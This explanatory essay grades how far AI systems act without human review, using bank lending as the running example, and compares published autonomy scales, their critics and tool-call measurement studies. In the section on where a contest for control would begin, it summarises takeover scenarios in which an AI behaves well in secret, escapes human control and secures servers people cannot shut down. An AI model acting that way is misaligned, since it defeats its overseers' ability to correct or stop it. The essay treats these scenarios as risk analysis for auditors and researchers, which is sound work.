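# Grading AI integration from advisory use to autonomous authority

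## What is being graded and why it matters

Organisations use AI systems to advise people, to prepare actions for people to approve, and to act before anyone reviews the decision. Grading AI integration means working out which of these a particular use is. The main people who need such grades are auditors, regulators and managers, who want to know whether anybody could have stopped a bad decision. Researchers who study the long-run risks of AI can also use these grades to help estimate how much power AI systems would already hold if some of them began to act against human wishes. Bank lending is a good first example because lenders already use software at more than one of these levels.

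### One lending desk, three levels

Suppose a bank has software that estimates how likely each small-loan applicant is to repay. The bank can use it in three ways.

In *advisory use*, the AI system gives information or a recommendation, and a person makes and carries out the decision. For example, the software scores a loan application, perhaps with a paragraph of reasons, and the loan officer reads the file, decides and enters the decision herself. Banks already work this way with business borrowers. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), AI tools score the borrowers and draft the loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. Lenders also use advisory AI after making a loan. The Egyptian lender MNT-Halan has a tool that shows staff which overdue loans to chase each month, according to EnterpriseAM's *Can AI promise Egypt's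 lenders more borrowers and fewer bad loans?* (2026).

In *approved use*, the AI system proposes a specific action, which takes effect only if a person accepts it. The software now fills in the amount, the interest rate and the term, and the offer waits in a queue until an officer clicks to accept it.

In *unreviewed action*, the AI system's action takes effect before anyone examines it. For example, a loan applicant fills in a form and receives the money without a person reviewing the decision. Upstart, an American marketplace that connects borrowers with more than 100 banks and credit unions, claims that over 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* gives 91% for the third quarter of 2025, citing the company's own presentation. Both figures cover only Upstart's staff, so the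 partner banks may still review some loans. Klivvr, another Egyptian firm, expects to let AI software make lending decisions without human approval soon, according to EnterpriseAM.

| Level | What the loan software does | What the officer does | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory use | Scores the applicant | Decides, and carries out the decision | No loan |
| Approved use | Drafts a complete offer | Accepts or rejects it | No loan |
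| Unreviewed action | Grants or refuses the loan | Nothing beforehand | The loan goes out anyway |

The last column is the quickest way to spot unreviewed action. Advisory use and approved use both stop when the officer goes home. Advisory use takes more work from her than approved use, because she has to put the decision together herself instead of only consenting to a finished one.

A person may still watch over unreviewed action and step in when something goes wrong. Military writers call this being "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where a human has to give the order before a robot weapon may fire. Under the definitions above, action with a human on the loop is still unreviewed because it takes effect before anyone has examined it.

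The speed of a decision is a poor guide to the level of AI integration. Deutsche Bank's technology chief told Reuters in October 2026 that AI had cut decisions on some smaller corporate loans from weeks to minutes (Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*). A decision takes minutes whether the system lends by itself or an officer clicks to approve a finished proposal, so a grader has to find out what happens between the proposal and the release of the money.

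A whole bank is too broad to grade, as the same interview shows. For multinational companies the time fell from months to weeks, so one project covers at least two kinds of lending, and people may play a different part in each. Each grade therefore applies to a *decision stream*, a set of similar decisions that the same system handles under the same rules. Small personal loans might form one stream, loans to multinationals another, and the monthly list of overdue accounts a third. If Upstart's staff handle the remaining tenth of its loans under different rules, that tenth is a separate stream with its own grade.

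The term *AI agent* can also cause confusion. An AI agent is a system that people give a task and that then carries out the steps itself, such as looking things up, operating other software, sending messages or moving money. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a very capable future system that would not just answer questions but would take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would. "Agent" describes what a system is able to do, while the level describes what an organisation lets it do without review. An agent can prepare an entire loan and then wait for a signature, while a plain scoring formula that nobody would call an agent can reject applicants without review. Outside companies' AI agents may be able to move bank customers' money, but Reuters reports that major American banks have begun to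 block them from operating inside customer accounts.

### Who may decide, and who does

So far the levels describe who has to do what before a loan goes out, but not who is really choosing. Economists studied this problem in companies long before AI, and two of their terms apply well here. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to make a decision. *Real authority* is effective control over what gets decided, whoever holds the right. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, but top managers often control the board, and those managers in turn approve much of what their divisions propose with little scrutiny. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives these examples and a theory of why one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority.

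In their explanation, a boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she holds back if he knows much more than she does and their interests are not too far apart, because by overruling him blindly she would probably pick something worse. She therefore approves his choice, which gives him real authority without any formal authority.

The arithmetic is short. Let *E* be the chance that the boss learns the facts for herself, and *e* the chance that the subordinate does. Let *B* be her profit from the project she would choose if she knew everything, and α, a number above 0 and at most 1, the fraction of that profit she can expect from the project he would choose. With the right to decide in her hands, her expected payoff is

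*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*, minus the cost of finding things out.

The first term covers the cases where the boss knows the facts and decides. The second covers the cases where only the subordinate knows them and the boss accepts his proposal. In lending, the loan officer is the boss and the software is the subordinate. Suppose she has time to examine one application in ten properly (*E* = 0.1), the software always has a proposal ready (*e* = 1), and its choices are worth 95% of the best ones (α = 0.95). She signs every loan but decides only a tenth of them. Before the cost of checking, the bank loses only 4.5% of the best attainable profit, so signing without looking is quite sensible and need not be a sign of laziness.

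Aghion and Tirole's model fits software less well than it fits a human subordinate in two ways. Their subordinate has a career and comforts of his own, so his favourite project may differ from his superior's. A credit model has neither, but its proposals can still drift from what the bank wants. EnterpriseAM gives the example of a model trained on a lender's past borrowers, which may shut out women, informal workers and young people if they barely appear in that data. The second difference matters more. Aghion and Tirole treat α as given, but a bank with new software does not know α, and checking the proposals is one of the main ways it could find out.

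Several of the factors that Aghion and Tirole list as shifting real authority to subordinates are easy to recognise on a lending desk: a boss with too much to oversee, urgent decisions, and responsibility split among several superiors. Ahmed Abaza, whose firm Synapse Analytics sells credit software, told EnterpriseAM that banks which once approved about 10,000 people a month may end up approving 10,000 a day. This is a seller's claim, but if it is right, a bank with 20 officers working eight-hour days would need each officer to approve 500 loans a day, at just under a minute each, before spending any time on refusals. This overload follows from the reason for automating. EnterpriseAM cites a World Bank Group note which found that deciding each small loan by hand can use up much of what the lender earns on it. Automation saves money by cutting the staff time that careful checking needs, so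 a bank that keeps an officer who really checks gives up part of the saving.

*Nominal approval*, or rubber-stamping, occurs when a person formally accepts each proposal but would not stop a bad one. It differs from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Automation bias is a habit of people and only one possible cause of nominal approval, which is a condition of a decision stream. A loan officer with no bias at all still approves nominally if she has 50 seconds and no access to the file. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) gives a longer list of causes: the person in the loop may lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify the system's advice. A good track record makes the problem worse because staff find the advice harder to challenge. Fear of blame also makes it worse because following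 the system is a safe excuse if the loan goes bad.

An AI system that only gives advice still has real authority if everyone follows that advice. Automation bias can therefore weaken human control in advisory use as easily as in use where a human must approve the system's actions. The levels describe formal authority, so grading becomes difficult when real authority has moved elsewhere.

### Where a contest for control would begin

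People who study threats to civilisation care about the grades because the AI system in the best-known takeover stories starts out in a very different position from the systems that organisations run. Few people would see a loan scorer, for example, as a threat of that kind.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end point of those stories a *decisive strategic advantage*. An AI system has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, 2016). How large an advantage this takes depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes. Bostrom's definition is also quite vague. In *Evaluating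 Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes a stricter test, under which an actor must be able, and plausibly willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing to develop its own. Sotala (2018) adds a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths (*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*).

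A contest for control might end in a decisive strategic advantage. The *starting position* is the access, resources, authority and trust an AI system already has when the contest begins. For the loan software, these would be the customer files it can read, the money it can lend, its permission to lend without a signature, and the officers' habit of believing its scores.

In many takeover arguments, the AI starts with almost no power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide, summarises a scenario from Bostrom's book in which researchers build an AI system that becomes good at improving itself. The system then prepares in secret, behaving well and escaping human control if it needs to, and only afterwards acts in the open. Sotala writes that such stories usually assume that the developers want to keep the system strictly confined, so it must gather resources either under their watch or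 after escaping. In Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, hostile AI systems first have to secure property and servers that humans cannot shut down, perhaps by recruiting people to rent them.

The same writers also describe the other case. Karnofsky expects that, by default, people will use AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, including in high-level company decisions and perhaps to control robots and military drones. Sotala imagines owners putting a system in charge of a major corporation. He also imagines a system that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it. These are speculations about systems far more capable than today's, and Karnofsky calls his own account speculative. But people have already handed authority to automated systems. Lenders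 have done it with loans, and financial firms did it years ago with trading, where a software glitch cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. An AI system that already held such authority would have less to acquire, and perhaps nothing to escape from.

A grader therefore has two questions to answer. The first is how to treat approval that stops nothing. If the bank's officers accept every proposal, including bad ones, the stream is approved use on paper, but loans go out just as they would under unreviewed action. A grader who goes by the paper gives the bank a better grade merely for adding an approval step. The executives who told EnterpriseAM that they want a human in the loop could have one this way without changing the outcome of any loan. A grader who goes only by the effect misses a real difference, because the officer still has the right to refuse, and the bank could make that right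 meaningful by giving her time and information. It is also hard to tell from outside whether officers who accept everything have stopped reading or the proposals happen to be good.

The other question is which levels add to an AI system's starting position. Only unreviewed action gives the system permission to act without anyone's consent, but advice can also add to its position, as with Sotala's never-wrong adviser. Unreviewed action may add very little if staff can undo it the next morning. How much advice and nominal approval add depends largely on whether people would keep accepting the system's proposals once they turned harmful, or merely strange. Officers who pass ten thousand ordinary loans without reading them might still balk at one that sends the bank's reserves to a stranger.

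## The scales in use and the objections to them

Advisory use, approved use and unreviewed action are a short version of scales that engineers have been writing since the 1970s. A grader will often see one of the longer scales first, perhaps in a brochure that promises "Level 3 autonomy", and will have to work out what that means for a loan desk. This is difficult because two scales can use the same number for different arrangements.

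### Ten ways to share a decision

The oldest scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), in which Sheridan and Verplank reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles that find and recover objects. They listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. Most later writers use the wording of a 2000 article by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which runs roughly as follows.

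| Rung | What the computer does | Level on the loan desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | No AI use |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Advisory use |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advisory use |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advisory use |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approved use |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | Unreviewed action, with a veto window |
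| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Unreviewed action |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if she asks | Unreviewed action |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | Unreviewed action |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Unreviewed action |

Rung 6 is hard to classify because the officer can stop a loan before it goes out, as she can in approved use, but her silence counts as consent. If she goes home, the loan goes out anyway, so the stream belongs under unreviewed action. A long veto window is of limited help when there are many loans. An officer with 500 loans to get through in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, even with a two-hour window, which would keep about 125 loans waiting at any moment.

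Rungs 7 to 10 differ mainly in what people find out afterwards. On rung 7 the officer gets a notice of every loan, while on rung 9 the software picks which loans to report. The three-level scale groups these four rungs together, so a grader who wants to know whether staff could have reversed a bad loan the next morning should also record the rung.

### Four stages instead of one line

The ten rungs work badly for software that never suggests a decision. A tool that only estimates a loan applicant's chance of repaying does not fit rung 2, 3 or 4, because on each of those the computer offers options. The 2000 article, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, dealt with this by splitting the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system gets four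 grades instead of one.

| Stage | Advisory use | Approved use | Unreviewed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering the records | Software | Software | Software |
| Estimating the risk | Software | Software | Software |
| Deciding | Officer | Software proposes, officer accepts | Software |
| Paying out | Officer | Software, once the officer accepts | Software |

The first two rows are the same in all three columns, so an advisory tool can do as much of the early work as a fully automatic one. Much of its influence comes from that work. Suppose one bank's tool shows the officer the whole file with a score beside it, and another's shows only the score and a few reasons. Both tools are advisory, but the officer at the second bank cannot check the case because the software has already selected what she sees.

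*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI models that write, defend and test software, has a scale that covers the deciding and acting stages and adds a condition on the quality of the approval. At level 2, a person approves each action, and the approval counts only if she could see the evidence, where it came from and how uncertain it is, and had formed her own view before seeing the machine's recommendation. At level 3, people set limits in advance and the machine acts within them. A person can veto or halt it, and later audits a sample.

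The loan officer whose queue is full of finished offers would not meet that definition of level 2, since she sees the recommendation first. Such a strict definition excludes many cases where approval is only nominal. It also requires a grader to find out how officers actually work, because checking whether the screen has an "accept" button is no longer enough to settle the level.

### Driving levels outside the car

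The best-known scale is J3016, which the standards body SAE International publishes for cars and which has six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 one automated system assists. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions while the driver stays engaged. At level 3 it handles all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver in those conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere.

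This scale has no level for systems that need human approval for each action, presumably because no driver could approve each turn of the wheel. Lending in which an officer approves each loan therefore doesn't fit on it. Small loans that the software issues on its own would be roughly level 3 if officers stand by for the cases it cannot handle, and level 4 if the bank needs nobody on call for that type of loan.

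People have applied the driving levels to office software, but the numbers mean different things there. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), a level 2 system detects problems and recommends actions from a fixed catalogue, and a human decides whether to carry them out, whereas a level 2 car steers and controls its own speed. A vendor who advertises "Level 2" could therefore mean a system that gives advice or one that acts continuously while somebody watches.

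### Scales written for AI agents

Newer scales grade AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role its user plays: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed the agent to work without its user, so the same model could be used in an agent at any of the five levels.

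They illustrate this with a single request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model and its tools fixed.

- With an *operator* (level 1), the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report when she wants it.
- With a *collaborator* (level 2), both work from a plan that the user can edit, and she can take over any of the agent's work.
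- With a *consultant* (level 3), the agent leads and asks for direction. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over.
- With an *approver* (level 4), the agent comes to her only when it is stuck or needs her to sign something off.
- With an *observer* (level 5), the agent produces the finished report alone. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch.

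The word "approver" can mislead anyone grading a loan desk. An officer who accepts every offer looks like an approver, because the software does all of the preparation and she only confirms. But an agent at level 1 also needs the user's approval before it carries out its own suggestions, and Feng and colleagues use an agent that must consult its user before every action as an example of low autonomy. A grader would therefore put approved use at level 1 by counting how often the software has to stop, or at level 4 by counting how much of the work it does.

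Level 4 also allows some unreviewed action, because the user can name in advance the actions that need her approval and the agent does the rest. If a bank required approval only for loans above $20,000, every smaller loan would be issued without review, though the system as a whole would still have an "approver". Treating the larger and smaller loans as two separate decision streams fixes this. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping at this level as an open question, and they accept that one easy approval can make two levels equally risky.

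The ambiguity matters because others build on the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, uses the same five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. Two assessors who place the same approval queue at different levels could therefore ask for very different controls.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels instead. The scale runs from A.0, where the system can do only what its owner dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. Advisory loan scoring is about A.1, where the system automates a single task and people directly oversee the rest. Approved use is closest to A.3, where the system does most of the work but relies on a person for the critical decisions. Unreviewed lending is A.4 if people still handle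 the exceptions.

Autonomy is only one of the four measures Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use. The others are how complex the agent's goals are, how general it is, and its *efficacy*, meaning how much it can change in the world. They illustrate efficacy by contrasting a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can make trades worth millions of dollars. Their efficacy grid separates agents that work only through people from agents that act on physical objects. Software that pays out loans fits neither description very well, since it transfers the money without a person's involvement, and a bank transfer is not a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grid as initial guidance that needs more work.

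Zheng, Dong and colleagues wrote the scale in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) for ExxonMobil, where they work. It rates what an agent can do (C1 to C5) separately from what the company permits it to do (A1 to A5), and the capability level limits how high the permission level can go. At A1 the agent carries out a small task when a person calls it. At A2 it only advises. At A3 it carries out several steps under supervision, at A4 it pursues goals within fixed limits while nobody approves the individual steps, and at A5 people set only the policies. Approved lending would be A3, but that level also admits actions that nobody has approved, as long as people can reverse them or limit the damage. A3 therefore doesn't separate approved use from unreviewed action, which is the distinction that matters most to an auditor.

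The closest match to the three levels is in *AI-GRACE* (2026), a method for planning an agent's deployment. At level 1 the agent makes a recommendation, which a person decides on and carries out. At level 2 the agent can look things up and prepare freely, but a person must explicitly approve each consequential action. At level 3 it carries out a defined class of actions without individual approval. Level 4 is a broader version of level 3. *AI-GRACE* warns that the level number does not measure risk, and that a recommendation can have serious effects even if the system never acts.

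All of these scales assign a system a fairly fixed level. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that the level should change with circumstances. Shajari's levels, A0 to A4, are for a trading agent, and Shajari does not claim that they suit other fields. In one test the agent began at A3, free to place live orders of up to $10,000. The test then switched the market to conditions in which nobody had evaluated the agent. Although the agent had not changed, the control software cut it to A1, where it could only propose practice orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. The software restored the agent's authority when the old conditions came back.

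Another of Shajari's tests applied two sets of rules to the same facts. The cautious rules put the agent at A1, while the more tolerant rules kept it at A3 with a limit of $5,000. The A3 limit was therefore twice as high in one test as in the other, a difference the level alone would not reveal. These software tests, run with a simulated broker, show that a level can move automatically, but not that moving it would prevent losses. They give graders a reason to date every grade and ask what would change it.

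### Where the scales disagree

The table below places the three versions of the loan desk on each scale. The placements are judgements based on the published definitions, and a careful grader could disagree with several of them.

| Scale | Advisory use | Approved use | Unreviewed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 2 to 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
| SAE driving levels | No match | No match | 3 or 4 |
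| *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* | 2 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 | 1 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.1 | A.3 | A.4 or A.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A2 | A3 | A3 to A5 |
| *AI-GRACE* | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Shajari (trading tests) | Not tested | A1 | A3 |

Conflicting labels are the lesser problem. "A1" means a proposal awaiting approval in Shajari's scale, a small task done on command in Zheng and colleagues' scale, and, written "A.1", one automated task in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. A grader can avoid confusion by always naming the scale.

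A deeper disagreement is about the order of the levels. Zheng and colleagues rank advice above carrying out a small task on command, as does *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*. Someone who thinks of advice as the lowest level will find this backwards. On the four-stage model, a payment script that sends money when an officer presses a button is high on acting, though it chooses nothing. A loan scorer, which does much of the choosing but never acts, is high on analysing. The model does not rank either one higher overall.

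Shajari counts one grant of authority as no greater than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect. If each is more permissive in some respect, neither ranks above the other. For example, software that lends up to $500 without review has more freedom than software that drafts $5 million loans for a hurried officer to sign, but far less money passes through it. A scale based only on review has to rank the $500 software higher.

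### The case against levels

The US Defense Department had paid for many studies of "levels of autonomy" when the Defense Science Board, which advises it, told it to abandon them. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the board called the studies unhelpful to designers, and even counter-productive, because they focused on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. The board also objected that levels suggest a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when in practice a machine can be at several levels at once, performing one function alone while another waits for a person. It wanted designers to consider instead who in the chain of command uses each system, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what the design gives up in exchange for what it gains.

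The board thought that the armed forces were underusing autonomy, and it partly blamed levels for steering designers towards separate functions that did not add up to a resilient system. That complaint is about design rather than grading, but the point about several levels at once does apply to grading. On the loan desk, for example, the software gathers records on its own but holds its offers for the officer.

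*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) responds to the board's report and quotes it at length, so the two are not independent. Its main addition is that "autonomy" mixes *self-sufficiency*, whether a machine can manage by itself, with *self-directedness*, whether people let it. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness, because engineers who feared an expensive failure managed them closely from Earth. Giving a machine more freedom than it has the ability to handle is over-trust. Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that levels do not always have a clear order and that they mean little without the task and its setting.

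The confusion they describe persists. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, define autonomy as an agent's capacity to work without outside guidance, while Feng and colleagues define it as a design choice separate from capability. If a bank buys a "highly autonomous" agent and makes it wait for signatures, the agent scores high on the first definition and possibly low on the second.

Shneiderman (2020) also objects to using a single scale. People who write such scales usually assume that humans lose control as machines gain autonomy. He instead puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. A lender might, for instance, automate every small loan and still let staff set firm limits, see clearly what is being lent and stop the lending quickly.

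The harshest criticism concerns whether a system's level predicts how its operators will perform, as researchers who study how people work with machines had hoped. Their best-known prediction, the "lumberjack effect" (the taller the tree, the harder it falls), is that more automation improves routine work but leaves operators less aware of what is going on and worse at taking over when the machine fails. If this held everywhere, a grader could infer part of a system's risk from its level.

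A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 studies and found support for the effect. But Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 used anyone other than students. They examined those four and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. They report rank correlations, which are 1 if performance always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls. For routine performance on the main task, the correlation was about −0.8 in one study, 0 in three and 1 in the other. Among the nuclear operators, awareness of the situation increased with automation, contrary to the prediction.

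Five studies cannot settle the matter. The zeros stand for differences that were not statistically significant, so a small study could miss a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method behind these figures, and they had not yet published the nuclear experiment. They are more convincing on the narrower claim that results from students in a laboratory are a poor guide to experts doing complex work.

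Some practitioners have dropped levels after trying them. According to a report for American aviation authorities that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, several airlines' policies at first defined cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. The airlines gave this up after some experience, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a hierarchy. Jamieson and Skraaning also give an anecdote from a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone there found levels useful and nobody said yes.

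### What the defenders reply

Jamieson and Skraaning were answering David Kaber, an engineering professor who had helped develop the scales. His 1999 paper with Mica Endsley, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored middle levels as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what the machine was doing. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber admits that the experiments conflict but would keep levels because they are handy and researchers should not discard their best tool before they have a replacement. He wants more detailed levels that describe how people respond to each one.

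Jamieson and Skraaning reply that after 65 years the poor predictions probably come from a faulty concept, which more detail will not fix. They have the stronger argument on the question of a replacement, at least for prediction, because a designer who relies on a bad forecast can be worse off than one who knows she has none. But classifying a system is different from forecasting how its operators will behave, and levels can still be useful for classification even if they predict behavior poorly.

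Several other researchers in the exchange said something similar. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, summarises their replies. Mary Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems, which is close to an endorsement for grading, since grading is a form of classification. Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does what but leave out who could do what. Endsley kept levels as one variable in a larger model. Wickens, who helped develop the four-stage model, defended the approach more fully in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

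*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) reports that Sheridan, who originated the levels of automation, wrote in 2018 that he had never intended them as "a prescription for designing automation". His remark answers critics who blame levels for bad designs, but it gives little support to people who use levels to design or regulate cars. Sheridan named the American road regulator's driving categories as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

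The driving levels also show how classification can go wrong. Canellas and Haga quote a clause in the SAE standard under which levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's intent. At level 2, the driver is supposed to supervise at all times, although researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep monitoring for long. Canellas and Haga count five fatal Tesla crashes at that level. After one of them, in 2018, Tesla said the crash could only have happened because the driver was not paying attention.

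A bank can make the same mistake by grading a stream as approved use because its policy requires officers to check every loan. This objection is more damaging to a grader than the critics' arguments about design or prediction, because a grade that only repeats the policy adds no information.

### Choosing a scale

The three-level scale or *AI-GRACE*'s four levels are enough for an auditor who wants to know whether anyone could have stopped a bad loan, because both clearly separate systems that wait for consent from systems that do not. For systems that do not wait, levels 6 to 10 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale also distinguish whether staff had time to veto the decision and whether they were told about it afterwards.

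Other scales suit other purposes. The four stages are best for studying how advice shapes decisions, since the influence may lie in what the software gathers or hides. Feng and colleagues' roles suit a developer designing how an agent and its user will work together. A company that reviews many AI projects could follow Zheng and colleagues in separating how capable an agent is from how much freedom it has, so that a more capable agent does not get more freedom by default, but it should record whether a person really approves the actions of each A3 system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four measures are more useful to a regulator comparing a loan scorer with a driverless taxi. The driving levels are best used only for vehicles.

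A grader who is given someone else's grade should ask which scale it comes from and how that scale words the level. For a lending system, the grader should also ask whether the next loan will be issued if nobody does anything. If it will, the stream of loans is unreviewed action, whatever the system's advertised grade.

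## Choosing what to grade and what else to record

A grader has to decide what to grade before asking what happens if nobody acts. The smallest unit is a *tool call*, in which an AI system uses another program, for example to look up a record or send a payment. Larger units include a session of work, a whole task such as one loan, a decision stream and an entire organisation. People who measure AI use have tried most of these, and the choice of unit can completely change the answer.

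### One bank, five answers

A hypothetical bank uses software to handle 1,000 loans a day. The software grants 900 small loans without review, using four tool calls for each. An officer works through each of the 100 larger loans with the software, which makes 100 tool calls per loan, and then approves the offer. All the small loans go through in one session that an officer starts each morning, while each larger loan has its own session. How much of this lending involves a person?

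| Unit | Share with a person taking part |
|---|---|
| Tool call | 10,000 of 13,600, or 74% |
| Session | 101 of 101, or 100% |
| Task (one loan) | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Decision stream | None of the small loans, all of the large ones |
| Whole bank | "Yes", because officers take part somewhere |

All of these answers are true, but a bank that wanted to look careful would report the one based on sessions. Counting tool calls also makes the bank look careful, because long jobs involve more calls than short ones and the officers happen to work on the long jobs.

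The decision stream is the best unit to grade because a bank with two arrangements then gets two grades. Streams can differ in ways other than loan size. A bank that requires a signature during office hours but lets the software lend overnight has two streams, even if the loans are identical.

Dividing the work by software component is a mistake, however. Suppose one agent checks a loan applicant's income, a second sets the interest rate and a third pays out the loan. The first two only pass information along, so each would look harmless by itself. Zheng and colleagues had this problem at ExxonMobil when grading a group of agents that repairs gaps in data. They rated each agent C3 for capability but the group C4, because together the agents could take a request to "find and fix data gaps" and plan the whole job. They conclude that graders should assess the combined system. The *TrustX Agent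 Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* instead gives a group the highest risk tier of any of its members. That rule is easier to apply, but it would miss a group that is riskier than any of its parts.

### Scoring a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what grading by tool call involves. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which other companies' agents use to send requests to Anthropic's AI model, Claude. They analyzed individual tool calls because they had no reliable way to tell which requests belonged to the same session. They could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, where they could measure things like how long the agent ran and how often users interrupted it.

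Claude scored each sampled call from 1 to 10 for risk and again for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one meant it appeared to be operating independently. The researchers did not write criteria for each number, so they regard the scores as better for comparing actions than for judging any single one. They grouped similar calls and averaged the scores. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while fetching patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

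An auditor could not tell from either pair of numbers whether anyone had to approve the action. The autonomy score may even mislead her. A standing order to lend to everyone with a credit score above 700 is an explicit instruction, so software following it might score low on autonomy while issuing thousands of loans that nobody had reviewed.

Claude also judged how people supervised each call. About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to take part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, like editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on complex tasks, like writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this share drops because approving each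 step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who more often let an agent run without step-by-step approval.

The most important limit Anthropic states is that it had to analyse each call in isolation. Claude could see the instructions and conversation surrounding a call, but the researchers could not reconstruct how one action led to the next. This matters a great deal for interpreting the 0.8%. If every loan took 125 tool calls and the last one sent money that the bank could not recover, every loan would be irreversible even though only 0.8% of the calls were.

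The figures for human involvement can be too high or too low. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes found a person who was not there, for instance when a human message was only the material the agent was analysing. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer may review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic cannot see, so the 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the traffic.

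There are other reasons not to apply these percentages to a bank. Software engineering made up nearly half the calls, all of them involved one company's models, and the researchers could not tell real actions from tests, so some of the cryptocurrency trades may never have happened. A bank that grades its own software is in a better position because it can match each tool call to a loan and find out who, if anyone, looked at it.

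Grading larger units still requires judgement. For a report on AI in the economy, Anthropic (2026) had Claude rate how much autonomy people gave it in anonymised transcripts of their exchanges. A transcript keeps the steps together, but it can still contain several decisions that a bank treats under different rules.

### Rating a company's research

Anthropic has also graded its own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, presents its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, with six automation levels (AL0 to AL5). Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes the main ones:

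- At AL0, people do the task without AI.
- At AL3, the AI "collaborates", which means that it does large parts of the work under close human direction.
- At AL4, the AI "leads". It completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, the AI works fully autonomously.

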